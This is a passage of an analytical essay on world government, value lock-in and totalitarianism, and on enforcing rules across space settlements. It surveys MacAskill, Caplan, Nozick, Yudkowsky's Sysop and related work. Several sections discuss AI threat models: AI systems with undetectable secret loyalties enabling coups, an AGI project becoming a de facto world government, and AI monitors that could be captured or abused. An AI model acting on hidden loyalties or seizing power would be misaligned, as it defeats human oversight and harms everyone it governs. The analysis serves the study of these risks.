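Universalists who mostly approve of each other's rules are safer neighbours than parochial powers, as the second row shows. This may partly explain why liberal democracies have rarely fought one another, though they have to recognise each other as liberal first. Royce cites research on the Spanish-American War of 1898, when both countries were partly democratic but almost all Americans saw Spain as undemocratic.

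Hostile universalists could also bargain over conduct. If each gave up the practices the other hated most, and this raised v from −1 to 0 on both sides, peace would be worth 0.5 to each instead of 0. They would then have as much reason to avoid war as two parochial powers, even if neither liked the other's way of life.

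## How much does a single authority raise the risk of lock-in and dictatorship?

A single authority could stop two universalist powers from fighting over each other's rules, but if its own rules were bad, no other power could correct them. This is Bostrom's main worry about a singleton. He pointed out that when a state goes bad, its neighbours may overtake it in competition, invade it or take in people who leave. Their inventions may eventually reach it, and their success may encourage its people to reform or rebel. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*, and might have ruled for much longer if Vietnam had not invaded.

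The number of governments matters to someone with linear values because neighbours can help a bad state recover. If nobody could ever correct a bad government, ten governments that each had a 10% chance of being bad would on average leave a tenth of the world badly governed, and so would one world government with the same chance. Suppose that each year a good state has a 1% chance of turning bad and a bad state has a 4% chance of recovering, so that in the long run about a fifth of states are bad at any time. Now suppose that a world government is ten times less likely to turn bad but can never recover. The chance that it is bad passes one fifth after about 220 years and keeps rising. It could do better than separate states permanently only if its yearly chance of turning bad kept falling.

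Bostrom mentioned some lesser drawbacks, such as extra layers of bureaucracy and the danger of creating a singleton by force while others can still fight back. He also noted that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies, which would restore some of the missing examples. He thought life from Earth will more likely than not eventually form a singleton of some kind. If so, people who oppose every singleton may only be letting others decide which kind forms.

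### How values could be locked in

So far, no ruler has been able to control the distant future. Rulers die, their successors want other things, and institutions drift from their founders' aims. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), Will MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove all these limits, perhaps within the lifetimes of people alive today.

MacAskill draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The paper defines global value lock-in as happening at a particular time if many different values might have ended up guiding powerful actors before then, but only a much smaller set might afterwards. Society can still change within that set.

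Suppose a world government wants to keep its constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It builds all police and military robots to obey the constitution and to watch for anyone trying to build robots that don't. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all. The goals of the AGIs that do the daily work might shift as they learn, so the government regularly starts up an original copy to check them. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask what they had meant.

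Storing the values accurately is probably the easiest part. Suppose the government keeps 15 copies, each with a 1% chance per year of becoming corrupted, and repairs them every year to match the majority. This fails only if at least eight copies become corrupted in the same year. If the failures are independent, the chance of this happening in a billion years is about 0.06%. An attack or a design fault that affected all the copies at once would be a far greater danger.

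A ruler who didn't trust institutions could stay alive through medicine or as a digital copy. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers could also choose the preferences of the next generation. Their subjects would then sincerely approve of the regime, which would hardly need to watch or punish them.

A regime also has to survive surprises. New technologies, epidemics and foreign enemies have all brought down governments. But a world government would have no foreign enemies, and better forecasting would give it more warning of natural disasters. If people eventually invent nearly everything that can be invented, new technology will also stop causing upheavals.

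A regime doesn't need to have any of this ready when it begins. Leaders who can hold power for 10 years use the time to find ways to hold it for another 20, and then another 40, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the risk of losing power is 20% in the first period and halves in each later one. The regime then has about a 65% chance of lasting forever. If the risk instead stayed at 20% per period, the regime would certainly fall eventually, though it would have about an 11% chance of reaching its ten-thousandth year.

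A good government could use the same methods to protect itself from going bad, and it might feel obliged to. MacAskill points out that it could seem reckless to leave open the possibility that fascists would one day take over.

### Could such an order really last?

One objection is that nothing in politics has lasted very long so far. MacAskill replies that a ball on a roulette wheel also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The analogy shows that past change doesn't rule out future stability, but it doesn't help us estimate how likely stability is.

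Preserving a constitution's text does not guarantee that it will always be applied in the same way. The founders of a world constitution could not foresee every new kind of mind or weapon, and two faithful copies of an AGI might apply the same words to a new case differently. The government could consult the original copy, but it would have to teach that copy about the new situation, and what the copy learned might change it too. The application of vague ideals may therefore drift even if the text never changes. An instruction such as "obey this person" would be easier to preserve than "be just".

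The regime also has to get everything right at the start. If its designers keep the power to repair a faulty AGI, their successors can use that power to change its aims, but giving up the power may lock in an error that the designers would have hated.

80,000 Hours also emphasises how much a totalitarian regime would have to achieve. It would first have to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government. It would then have to eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. An existing world government would make this much easier, because whoever captured it would already dominate the world and have no outside competitors.

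MacAskill is not certain that lock-in will happen. He expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes differ) by about a third. Most of that reduction would come from causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans. This estimate is a personal judgement and depends heavily on his expectation that AGI will arrive soon and rapidly speed up technological progress.

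### Lock-in without a single ruler

Lock-in can happen even if power stays distributed. Two countries could inspect each other's systems and then build all their police and military AIs to obey a treaty between them. Neither country could then break the treaty, so a bad one could last as long as a bad constitution.

An early division of space could also be permanent. If each star system is easy to defend, whoever owns it first can keep it for as long as they like. If systems went to whoever claimed them first, the groups that are strongest when settlement begins would own nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Later owners could trade or give away what they had, but the first division would still strongly affect who ended up with what. The division might happen early. Forethought estimates that the sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send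 small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy beyond it.

Values could also become fixed without a dictator, through choices made in millions of separate households. If parents can choose their children's moral views, they may choose views that match their own, and the next generation would no longer question them. People might alter their own minds too, so that no evidence could shake their faith or party loyalty.

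But lock-in with many groups could preserve more variety than lock-in under one regime. If a thousand groups each keep their shares forever, a thousand sets of values may survive, and some groups may go on learning from the others. If one regime controls everything, its subjects can learn only from the variety it permits. A universalist would still see it as a serious loss if borders forever kept outsiders from stopping cruelty, though probably a smaller one than permanent rule over everyone by someone cruel.

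### Seizing power on the way

People who plan a limited and democratic world authority may not end up controlling it. In the past, overthrowing a government required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this protection.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three dangers, which Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) summarises. An organisation's AI systems might be loyal to its leader instead of to the organisation. They might have secret loyalties that nobody could detect. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. An elected head of government could gradually use AI systems loyal to them to replace officials who might have said no, without visibly breaking the law.

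A single project to build superintelligence could become a world government without anyone planning it. Its board would decide whose instructions the AI followed and settle any question that its rules left unclear. If the AI's work soon made up nearly the whole economy, the board would in effect be deciding what happened to the world, including whether to hand power back to governments or the public. Forethought therefore prefers a project run by several countries, or by one country in which power is widely spread. It fears that even a democracy might become autocratic once its economy and army no longer needed human workers.

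In an interview with Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar warned that more gradual changes, without a plot, could also leave a small elite in control of the world's main political and economic decisions. Power is already unevenly spread. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. If today's governments merged to form a world authority, many of its founders would never have faced a fair vote.

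A common authority could reduce some of these dangers. If it already existed, it could forbid exclusive access to the most dangerous systems and might stop a coup in a member state. But seizing it would also bring much more power than seizing one of today's roughly 200 governments, because someone who seized one of those would still have to deal with the others.

### Permanent totalitarianism

The best-known study of how long such a regime could last is the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan writes that totalitarian governments try to transform human nature as well as keep power, and that they killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Most were also fairly short-lived, and Caplan asks whether this was inherent in the system or a lucky accident.

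He concluded that it was mostly luck. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and it took a world war to remove him. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, secure even while millions starved. The weak point of their regimes was succession. The regimes softened later, when conditions were better, because the new leaders were less committed. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng moved towards a market economy, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms ended in the collapse of the Soviet Union.

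The leaders lost their commitment largely because freer countries existed. Officials who travelled could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime could shield its future leaders from outside ideas by cutting itself off, as North Korea and Albania did, but it would then fall behind its rivals in technology and might become easy to conquer.

A world government would not have this dilemma, because its elite would see no better society elsewhere and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thought that a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in Orwell's *1984*, would be almost as stable, because none of them would make the others look bad. The danger to such regimes would be secession, since each new country might liberalise. So dividing power among several states isn't enough to prevent lasting dictatorship if they all rule in the same way.

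Caplan expected better surveillance to matter less than most people think, because totalitarian regimes already controlled their populations well. He thought brain scans or genetic tests that kept secret sceptics out of the leadership would matter more, as would medicine that kept a dictator alive.

Caplan's explanation rests on very few cases, and he himself counted the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. People under a world regime could also compare it with the past, unless the regime destroyed or falsified every record. Provincial governors and generals can still fight one another when there is no foreign enemy, as they often did in the Roman Empire. A civil war could break a world government into several states again, some of them better than the one they replaced.

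Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one. He acknowledged that these figures involved guesswork. If those were the only two possibilities for the number of countries, his 5% estimate would imply about a one-in-five chance of a single world state.

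The difference between 0.1% and 25% overstates the danger of founding a democratic world government, because the 25% also covers the possibility that a dictator conquers every country. But even if founding an authority added only 5 percentage points to the risk of permanent totalitarianism, it would have to prevent at least a 5% chance of something equally bad to be worth creating. Bostrom's example of an easily made nuclear weapon might meet that test. Most of the problems that people want a world government to solve, such as trade disputes and even climate change, probably would not. Caplan worried that exaggerated fears of catastrophe would persuade people to unite the world and so cause a worse catastrophe.

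I know of no newer estimate with a firmer basis. There are no past world governments from which anyone could calculate a rate.

### Would a ruler come to want the right things?

All this might matter less if any ruler, given enough time and good advice, would come to want what is truly best. A surprising number of people who read drafts of MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Convergence and Compromise* thought that, for this reason, even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly great future, but Forethought doubts it.

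The hope has some basis. Many moral disagreements are really disagreements about facts, and very capable AI could settle those. It could also point out errors in reasoning and run billions of simulations of how a person's views would develop over millions of years. Moral views on issues such as slavery and the treatment of women have already improved a great deal.

But people today may agree partly because they need one another's approval. For example, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after years of pressure from the federal government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A world dictator would need nobody's approval and could avoid hearing opposing arguments. Much past progress also came from groups that campaigned for themselves. Chickens, of which humans slaughter some 200 million a day, can't do that, and neither could digital minds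 that their makers had designed never to complain.

Good advice doesn't help a ruler who doesn't want it. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their aims, not whether the aims are wrong. A religious ruler might welcome reflection as long as it couldn't lead to unbelief. Other rulers might learn what they would want if they were wiser and find it repellent.

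A ruler who owned everything would soon run out of ordinary things to buy, but there is currently only weak evidence that he might then turn to doing good. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, which is about 6% of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion in wealth would earn at a 5% return. A ruler could also spend galaxies on private projects, such as monuments or copies of himself.

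Forethought's main argument is that convergence is unlikely whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they do exist, they may be very strange by human standards. If nobody can believe a moral truth without being motivated to act on it, people may avoid learning truths that would require them to give up a lot. If people can believe a moral truth without being motivated by it, a ruler might know what was right and do something else.

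If there are no objective moral truths, the right outcome by a person's own standards is roughly what that person would want after reflection. People start with different views and would choose different ways to reflect. Even two people who became convinced that only happiness matters would still have to agree on which experiences are happiest and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. There are countless possible answers, and nothing would lead them both to the same one.

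This argument is strongest against the hope that a ruler would create a nearly best possible future, because Forethought believes that only a narrow range of futures would qualify. It is weaker against the hope that a ruler would stop torture, because people with very different ideals can agree on stopping it. A universalist who mainly wants to prevent the worst things therefore has more reason to expect agreement than one who wants the best possible future.

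But Forethought suggests that people who seek and win total power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. Some might torture their enemies for entertainment. Reflection could make such a person more consistent without making them kinder.

### One ruler, a hundred or ten thousand

The number of people who hold power matters if only a few people would converge on good values, but not if everyone would. Suppose one person in 1,000 holds a certain view, or would come to hold it after reflection, and the people in power are drawn at random. The chance that at least one of n people in power has the view is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is 0.1% for a single ruler, 9.5% for 100 people, and over 99.9% for 10,000.

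Spreading power doesn't change the view's expected share of resources, which is 0.1% in all three cases. A single ruler has a small chance of giving the view everything, while 10,000 people sharing power are almost certain to give it a little. For someone whose values are linear in resources, the two arrangements are equally good unless the people who hold the view can do more with a small share than spend it on themselves.

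They may be able to do so through trade. Suppose they want everyone to treat digital minds well and will spend all they have on getting others to agree. As in the earlier bargain over cruelty, if changing loses others a fraction c of what they want, a group with a share s can compensate them for changing in a fraction s/c of all regions, up to the whole. The table gives the average fraction of the world that changes.

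| What others lose by changing | One ruler | 100 holders of power | 10,000 holders of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 20% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 2% | 2% |
| Everything | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Distributing power widely is very valuable when a minority can trade for a concession that requires the others to give up little. If they would have to give up a lot, going from 100 holders of power to 10,000 adds nothing, and if the minority's use of resources completely excludes the others' use, one ruler is as good as any number. The others might also make a small sacrifice without getting anything in return, or the minority might persuade them. A dictator's subjects could try persuasion too, but they would have nothing to offer in exchange and might not be free to speak.

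The same arithmetic applies to terrible views. If one person in 1,000 would use their resources for cruelty, a randomly chosen ruler would very probably not be cruel. Among 10,000 independent holders of power, the chance that none is cruel is about one in 22,000. Someone who would accept only a world entirely free of cruelty should therefore prefer one random ruler to 10,000 people who can't restrain each other. This argument no longer holds if the 10,000 can enforce a ban on cruelty. It is also somewhat weaker if rulers aren't chosen at random. If people who win total power are 50 times as likely as others to be cruel, the chance that a single ruler is cruel rises from 0.1% to 5%, and a cruel ruler would control everything.

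### Being wrong everywhere

Even without bad actors, universalists have a reason for caution, because their own values might be mistaken. A group that governs a tenth of the world by a mistaken ideal does a tenth as much damage as one that imposes it everywhere. That difference matters to a universalist group because, unlike a parochial one, it cares what its mistakes do to other people.

Past generations were wrong about things that now seem obvious. A world authority that had locked in the most humane laws of 1700 would probably have kept slavery, and it would have had no free society to learn from. Present values may contain equally serious errors, perhaps about animals or digital minds.

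We can use the earlier model to work out how confident a group would have to be in its values for total control to be better than a share. Suppose the group controls a tenth of everything, and other regions are worth 0.2 per unit. Each unit it runs is worth 1 if its values are right and −1 if they are wrong, judged by the values it would hold if it saw its mistake. With only a share, it can compare its results with its neighbours' and correct itself, so we can count its own region as worth 1 per unit in the long run, which makes the overall average 0.28. With total control, it never discovers the error. Control is then better only if the group is more than 64% likely to be right, even if taking power uses no resources and is certain to succeed. If a mistake would make each unit worth −5, as it might if the group failed to notice that its projects caused great suffering, the threshold rises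 to 88%.

A group needs much less confidence to ban one kind of conduct than to impose a plan for the whole world, because it has to be right only about that conduct. Someone can be nearly certain that torture is wrong without knowing what people should do with a galaxy.

The group can't read its chance of being right off the strength of its convictions, though. The Khmer Rouge were sure of theirs.

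## Can global rules be enforced without concentrating all power?

A group that is sure torture is wrong but unsure about most other things might want only a few guarantees everywhere, leaving the rest to whoever runs each region. Several writers have proposed arrangements like this. Each needs an enforcer, and an enforcer strong enough to stop any violator may also be strong enough to change the limits on its own power.

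Global rules are easier to enforce without concentrating all power when power is already widely spread. If ten equally strong groups set up a common force three times as strong as any one of them, the force can stop a single violator, and the ten groups together can still defeat it if it exceeds its powers. But if one of the ten has 60% of their combined strength, the force must be stronger than that group to restrain it, and the other nine then can't restrain the force without the big group's help. If the big group and the force make a deal, the others can't stop them.

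Even a good balance of power can shift slowly. If the force starts out as strong as three of the ten groups and grows by 2% a year while the groups don't grow, it will match all ten combined after about 61 years. No single year's growth would seem worth a war, and each group would rather leave the resistance to the others. The force would catch up sooner if it could also order the groups to disarm.

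### Communities that people can leave

The philosopher Robert Nozick described the best-known arrangement of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He doubted that any one society could be best for people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha and Henry Ford, so he proposed a framework in which people form whatever communities they like. Anyone may join a community that will admit them and leave one they dislike, but nobody may impose their vision on everyone else.

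A central authority would stop communities from invading one another and would settle disputes they couldn't resolve peacefully themselves. It would also enforce each person's right to leave, which Nozick admitted would be complicated. Someone might want to leave after the community had paid for their education in return for a promise to work there, or after committing a crime, or while they still had a family to support. The authority would have to decide what such people owed and what they could take with them. It would also have to make sure children learned about other ways of life, even if their parents objected.

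These tasks require courts, police and some say over schools. Nozick claimed that the framework was equivalent to a minimal state, which only protects people from force, theft and fraud. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports that the political theorist Chandran Kukathas denies this. Nozick wrote that he was ignoring the problem of how to keep the authority within its limits because he had nothing special to add to the literature on federations and checks and balances.

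Like Somin's option to vote with one's feet, Nozick's framework protects only people who know about the alternatives and are able to leave. *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* raises the case of parents in isolated communities who neglect their children's education so badly that the children couldn't manage anywhere else. Nozick also thought that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery, so his framework wouldn't satisfy someone who wants slavery to end everywhere.

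In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander filled in many of the missing details. In his story, a wizard reveals an unknown chain of islands, and like-minded people found communities there, each with its own charter. The communities then form a united government, UniGov, and all contribute to its army, whose only task at first is to stop invasions.

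UniGov soon takes on more tasks. It stops pollution that harms other islands and keeps communities from broadcasting media to neighbours who don't want it. Anyone who wants to leave home can get a free ticket at a UniGov embassy, and if their community uses any coercion to keep them, UniGov burns its city. Strict laws govern how parents raise children, and every child must take a class in which a UniGov representative describes the other communities and explains how to leave. People who leave a high-tax community after it has educated their children may have to keep paying higher taxes. UniGov rules the capital directly and lets anyone live there, which helps people no other community will admit.

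*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* describes UniGov's mandate as very narrow, and Alexander also thinks UniGov does very little. But by the end of his essay it has an army and powers over pollution, the media, education and taxes. There is a good reason for each of these powers, and a real authority might grow in the same way, by adding powers that each seem justified. Its compulsory class is especially open to abuse, because whoever writes it decides what counts as an unbiased view of the world.

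Alexander relies on loyalty to hold the system together. The islanders are proud of UniGov because it lets them live as they like and they see it as the champion of civilisation against a barbaric outside world. Citizens of a global version would have no outside world to unite against, and their pride might make them slow to resist if the government turned on them.

### An enforcer in the background

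UniGov's officials are human and might want more power. Bostrom warned against assuming that a singleton would have the faults of a large human bureaucracy, such as a tendency to expand its powers. A machine singleton that only guarded security in the background seems possible. But a singleton could by definition defeat any threat to its supremacy, so the machine's restraint would depend entirely on its goals.

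Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, sketched a machine of this kind in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He called it the Sysop, after the system operators who run computer networks. It would act as an operating system for the Solar System, and later for all of human space. People could do as they liked with the matter they owned, but if someone tried to turn theirs into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the attempt would fail and they would get the equivalent of an error message.

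Yudkowsky's motive was close to that of the group in the opening case. He considered a future like the one in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, where people live as software in separate communities called polises. If every new superintelligence founded its own polis, one would eventually attack the rest. Perfect defences would prevent this, but Yudkowsky thought the result would be even worse, because the rulers of a polis could create and torture trillions of victims and nobody could break in to stop them. Under the Sysop, people might still run their own communities on top of the common system, but the Sysop would step in if anyone tried to create and abuse another mind.

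Only the Sysop's own goals would limit it. Yudkowsky argued that humans abuse power because evolution rewarded their ancestors for it, and that a designed mind need not share the tendency. He acknowledged that his case for letting an AI acquire so much power depended on this claim. But an AI without that tendency could still misuse power. If its designers gave it a slightly wrong idea of what counts as a victim, it would apply that idea everywhere, and nobody could resist.

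In an email exchange, *Sysops and enlightened despots* (2001), the researcher Anders Sandberg argued that enlightened despots rule badly because they can't know enough about everyone's wishes. To do better, he argued, the Sysop would have to process about as much information as the society it watched. Whenever anything in that society became more complex, the Sysop would have to grow too, until most resources went to monitoring.

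Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, replied that the Sysop need only be as intelligent as the most complex single thing it encountered. It could simulate anything unfamiliar, remember the result and perhaps send copies of itself to new places as society spread. His reply doesn't address dangers that arise when many harmless things combine. And if the unfamiliar thing were a mind in agony, an accurate simulation of it might suffer too.

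The institute soon dropped the idea. Atkins said in the same exchange that the institute had removed nearly all references to the Sysop from its website months earlier, and Yudkowsky later called his writing from that period obsolete. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that an AI should act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, and the narrower the thing it prevented, the less agreement it would need. A ban on torture would therefore need much less agreement than a plan for the whole world, but the AI itself would judge how much people agreed.

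### If an AI project became the government

A global enforcer might also arise without anyone designing it. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Its board would already control the AGI, and if the AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might disarm every other military power without bloodshed and stop rivals from catching up. Nobody knows how fast or how concentrated such progress would be, but they think the possibility deserves serious attention because the stakes are high and they consider an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, fairly likely.

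If they are right, much depends on who runs the project. They would prefer a government to a private company, because a company's AGI might obey its chief executive, and corporate boards weren't designed to hold political power. They would prefer several governments to one, since the others could resist if one became authoritarian. They favour a coalition of democracies over a project that includes every country, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power to a global body. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

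The coalition's rules would be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate them after some years, as happened with the satellite organisation Intelsat. Larger countries would have more votes, because if every country had one vote, someone in a country of 3 million people would have more than 100 times the voting power of an American. Each country's number of votes would be fixed, because if votes increased as its population grew, a country could seize control by rapidly creating new citizens, perhaps digital ones. Countries outside the project would receive major benefits and credible assurances that it would respect their sovereignty, which would give them less reason to steal the technology or attack.

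MacAskill and Hadshar hold these views weakly. They claim only that the prospect of an accidental world government makes these features more desirable than they would otherwise be, not that the features are best all things considered. They also admit that fixed votes could become very disproportionate as populations change.

A more serious objection is that, by their own reasoning, the features that would make an accidental world government less dangerous would also make one more likely. They think a company is the least likely of the possible developers to end up ruling the world, because its government can take it over. A coalition is the hardest for outsiders to stop, because it has more military power and might include every country that is essential for making advanced chips.

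A coalition's project could carry a lower or higher risk of world autocracy than a company's, depending on how likely each is to dominate the world. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's project has a 10% chance of dominating the world and an 80% chance of then becoming an autocracy. The risk of a world autocracy is 8%. If a coalition's project has a 40% chance of dominating and a 15% chance of then becoming an autocracy, the risk is 6%. But if the coalition's chance of dominating is 60%, its risk is 9%, higher than the company's. MacAskill and Hadshar might reply that the 8% figure is too low, because a government would seize a successful company's project in a hurry and without partners.

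The safeguards would also be hardest to enforce once the project had succeeded. Intelsat's members could not have used its satellites to disarm one another. Once an AGI project could disarm everyone, the members who benefit from the temporary rules might refuse to renegotiate them, and outsiders could not hold the project to its assurances. Powell described the same problem between states whose relative power is changing. The assurances would be more credible if the project built its AGI to honour them and let outsiders check this while they could still object.

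MacAskill and Hadshar's case for leaving out some countries is also open to doubt. They point out that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more. But a board of ten governments is controlled by ten members, however many citizens they represent, and ten democracies may agree on things that most people elsewhere reject.

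### Law across light-years

All these designs assume that the enforcer can reach violators in time, which may not be possible between stars. Phil Torres argued in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018) that as people settle other planets, evolution and technology will turn them into different species with different cultures, who may struggle to understand one another's motives. Each may arm itself because it can't trust the rest, and the rest will see its weapons as a threat. Hobbes thought people on Earth escape this trap by submitting to a common power, the Leviathan. Torres thinks a cosmic Leviathan would fail because it would respond too slowly.

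Torres gives the example of a planet about 20 light-years away. If settlers there began torturing people, the news would take 20 years to reach Earth, and ships travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take another 80 to get there. At that speed, the delay in years is five times the distance in light-years, so victims near the centre of the galaxy, 26,000 light-years from Earth, would wait about 130,000 years for the ships.

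Torres also doubts that threats of retaliation would keep the peace. There could be billions of civilisations, so the victim of an attack might never learn who launched it. A first strike with powerful enough weapons might also leave nobody to retaliate. In an academic paper, Torres concluded that the longer people put off settling space, the better.

John Danaher examined that paper in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) and was less worried. He thought isolated settlements would have little reason to fight if they didn't compete for resources, and he asked why he should care what his neighbours 200 light-years away were doing. Someone with purely parochial values has no reason to care unless the neighbours are a threat, but a universalist cares even if they aren't. Distance may therefore remove most of the usual causes of war but still leave conflict over how others live.

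The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He pointed out that messages take minutes or hours within the Solar System, years or decades between nearby stars, and the thousands or millions of years that Torres's argument needs only on the scale of the galaxy or beyond. He compared the delays between nearby stars to those that ancient empires coped with. That comparison is generous, because a Roman governor waited only weeks or months for a reply from the capital, though much longer lives might make up for some of the difference.

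Ćirković's angriest objection was that if diversity inescapably leads to war, it will do so on Earth too, where new technology will probably make people far more varied and where enemies are much easier to reach. Anyone who accepts Torres's argument, he said, should therefore want a repressive power to suppress diversity everywhere. He found this repugnant and argued that the greatest evils in history, such as the Holocaust and Stalin's purges, came from attempts to impose uniformity. In a footnote, he added that much of his objection might also apply to Bostrom's singleton.

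Torres could answer that diversity is dangerous only where no common authority can keep the peace. A varied population on Earth could then live safely under such an authority, which could protect people from attack without making them alike. But the recommendation to delay space settlement is harder to defend against the charge of repression. Stopping every group on Earth from leaving for as long as the delay lasted would require a powerful global enforcer, even if it never had to act in other star systems.

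Ćirković also expected defenders to have an overwhelming advantage in interstellar wars. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances, and if they wanted resources, they could go to one of billions of undefended stars instead. If he is right, the wars that Torres fears are unlikely, but Parrack's worry about settlements that practise torture remains.

### Guards that travel with the settlers

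An enforcer that arrives with the settlers doesn't have this problem. The AI monitors that Finnveden suggests sending along could work like local versions of the Sysop. Each settlement's factories and computers might depend on a monitor that could stop torture and the building of certain weapons but had no other powers. If all the monitors followed the same instructions, they wouldn't need orders from a distant capital.

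How reliable monitors would have to be depends on the danger. If they failed to enforce a rule against cruelty in 1% of 10,000 settlements, a hundred settlements could practise cruelty, but a universalist with linear values would still get 99% of the rule's benefit. If a catastrophe can spread from one settlement to all the others, a single failure could be enough to endanger them all.

Stone, who had warned about such catastrophes, looked for solutions in 2026. One was to cap the resources that any settlement may own below the amount needed to cause a catastrophe. Only the enforcer could own more, so it could easily defeat anyone who broke the cap. Stone worried that settlements might pool their resources, that the enforcer might become corrupt or cause the catastrophe itself, and that the amount of surveillance needed would conflict with free will. Without an enforcer, settlements could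 unite against anyone who exceeded the cap, but among billions of civilisations a few would probably agree to ignore it.

Stone also considered a proposal that separates monitoring from the use of force. Monitors in each settlement's equipment would check for signs of a planned catastrophe, delete all other data and alert others, who would decide what to do. The monitors would have no weapons, which keeps the enforcer weak. The proposal would work best against slow projects, such as collecting a star's worth of energy for a dangerous experiment. An alert about torture would arrive years late, and might reach people who couldn't break through the settlement's defences.

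Stone declined to pick a favourite plan, so as not to help lock one in, and expected wiser people with better tools to improve on all of them. Others want rules in place before people settle space. Caleb Peppiatt argues in *The Case Against The Stars* (2026) that no irreversible settlement should begin until someone has demonstrated robust constraints that limit suffering. This would rule out sending microbes to other stars and founding independent colonies that could expand further. Kovic (2021) wants work on governing space settlement to start now, but notes that space governance has made almost no progress in recent decades and is unsure whether rules will come in time.

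Monitors that can act also need someone who can correct them, because their first instructions will contain mistakes and new kinds of mind will appear that nobody had thought of. But as with an AGI built to guard a constitution, anyone able to correct the monitors could also change their aims, and would therefore control every settlement.

A compromise is to require the consent of several independent groups. Suppose ten groups each hold a key. At any given time, each group has a 10% chance of having leaders who would approve an abuse of the monitors, and an 80% chance of approving a correction the monitors need.

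| Keys required | Chance that an abuse passes | Chance that a needed correction passes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 1 in 6,800 | 97% |
| 8 of 10 | 1 in 2.7 million | 68% |
| All 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 11% |

The figures that support requiring six keys assume that the groups decide independently. If all ten take advice from the same AI system, or fear the same neighbour, they may approve the same abuse. Distance is also a problem, because a vote that includes both edges of the galaxy would take about 100,000 years. Each region would probably need its own keys, and the regions' rules would drift apart.

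The keys also protect people only if nobody can bypass them. A monitor that had gone wrong might ignore the vote, so settlements would need enough strength of their own to shut it down, just as the ten groups needed to be able to defeat their common force. But a settlement that can shut down a faulty monitor can also shut down a working one so that it can torture people. Someone who mainly wants less cruelty can accept that some settlements will do this, because a weaker enforcer is also less dangerous. Someone who fears a catastrophe that any one settlement could start will find this much harder to accept.
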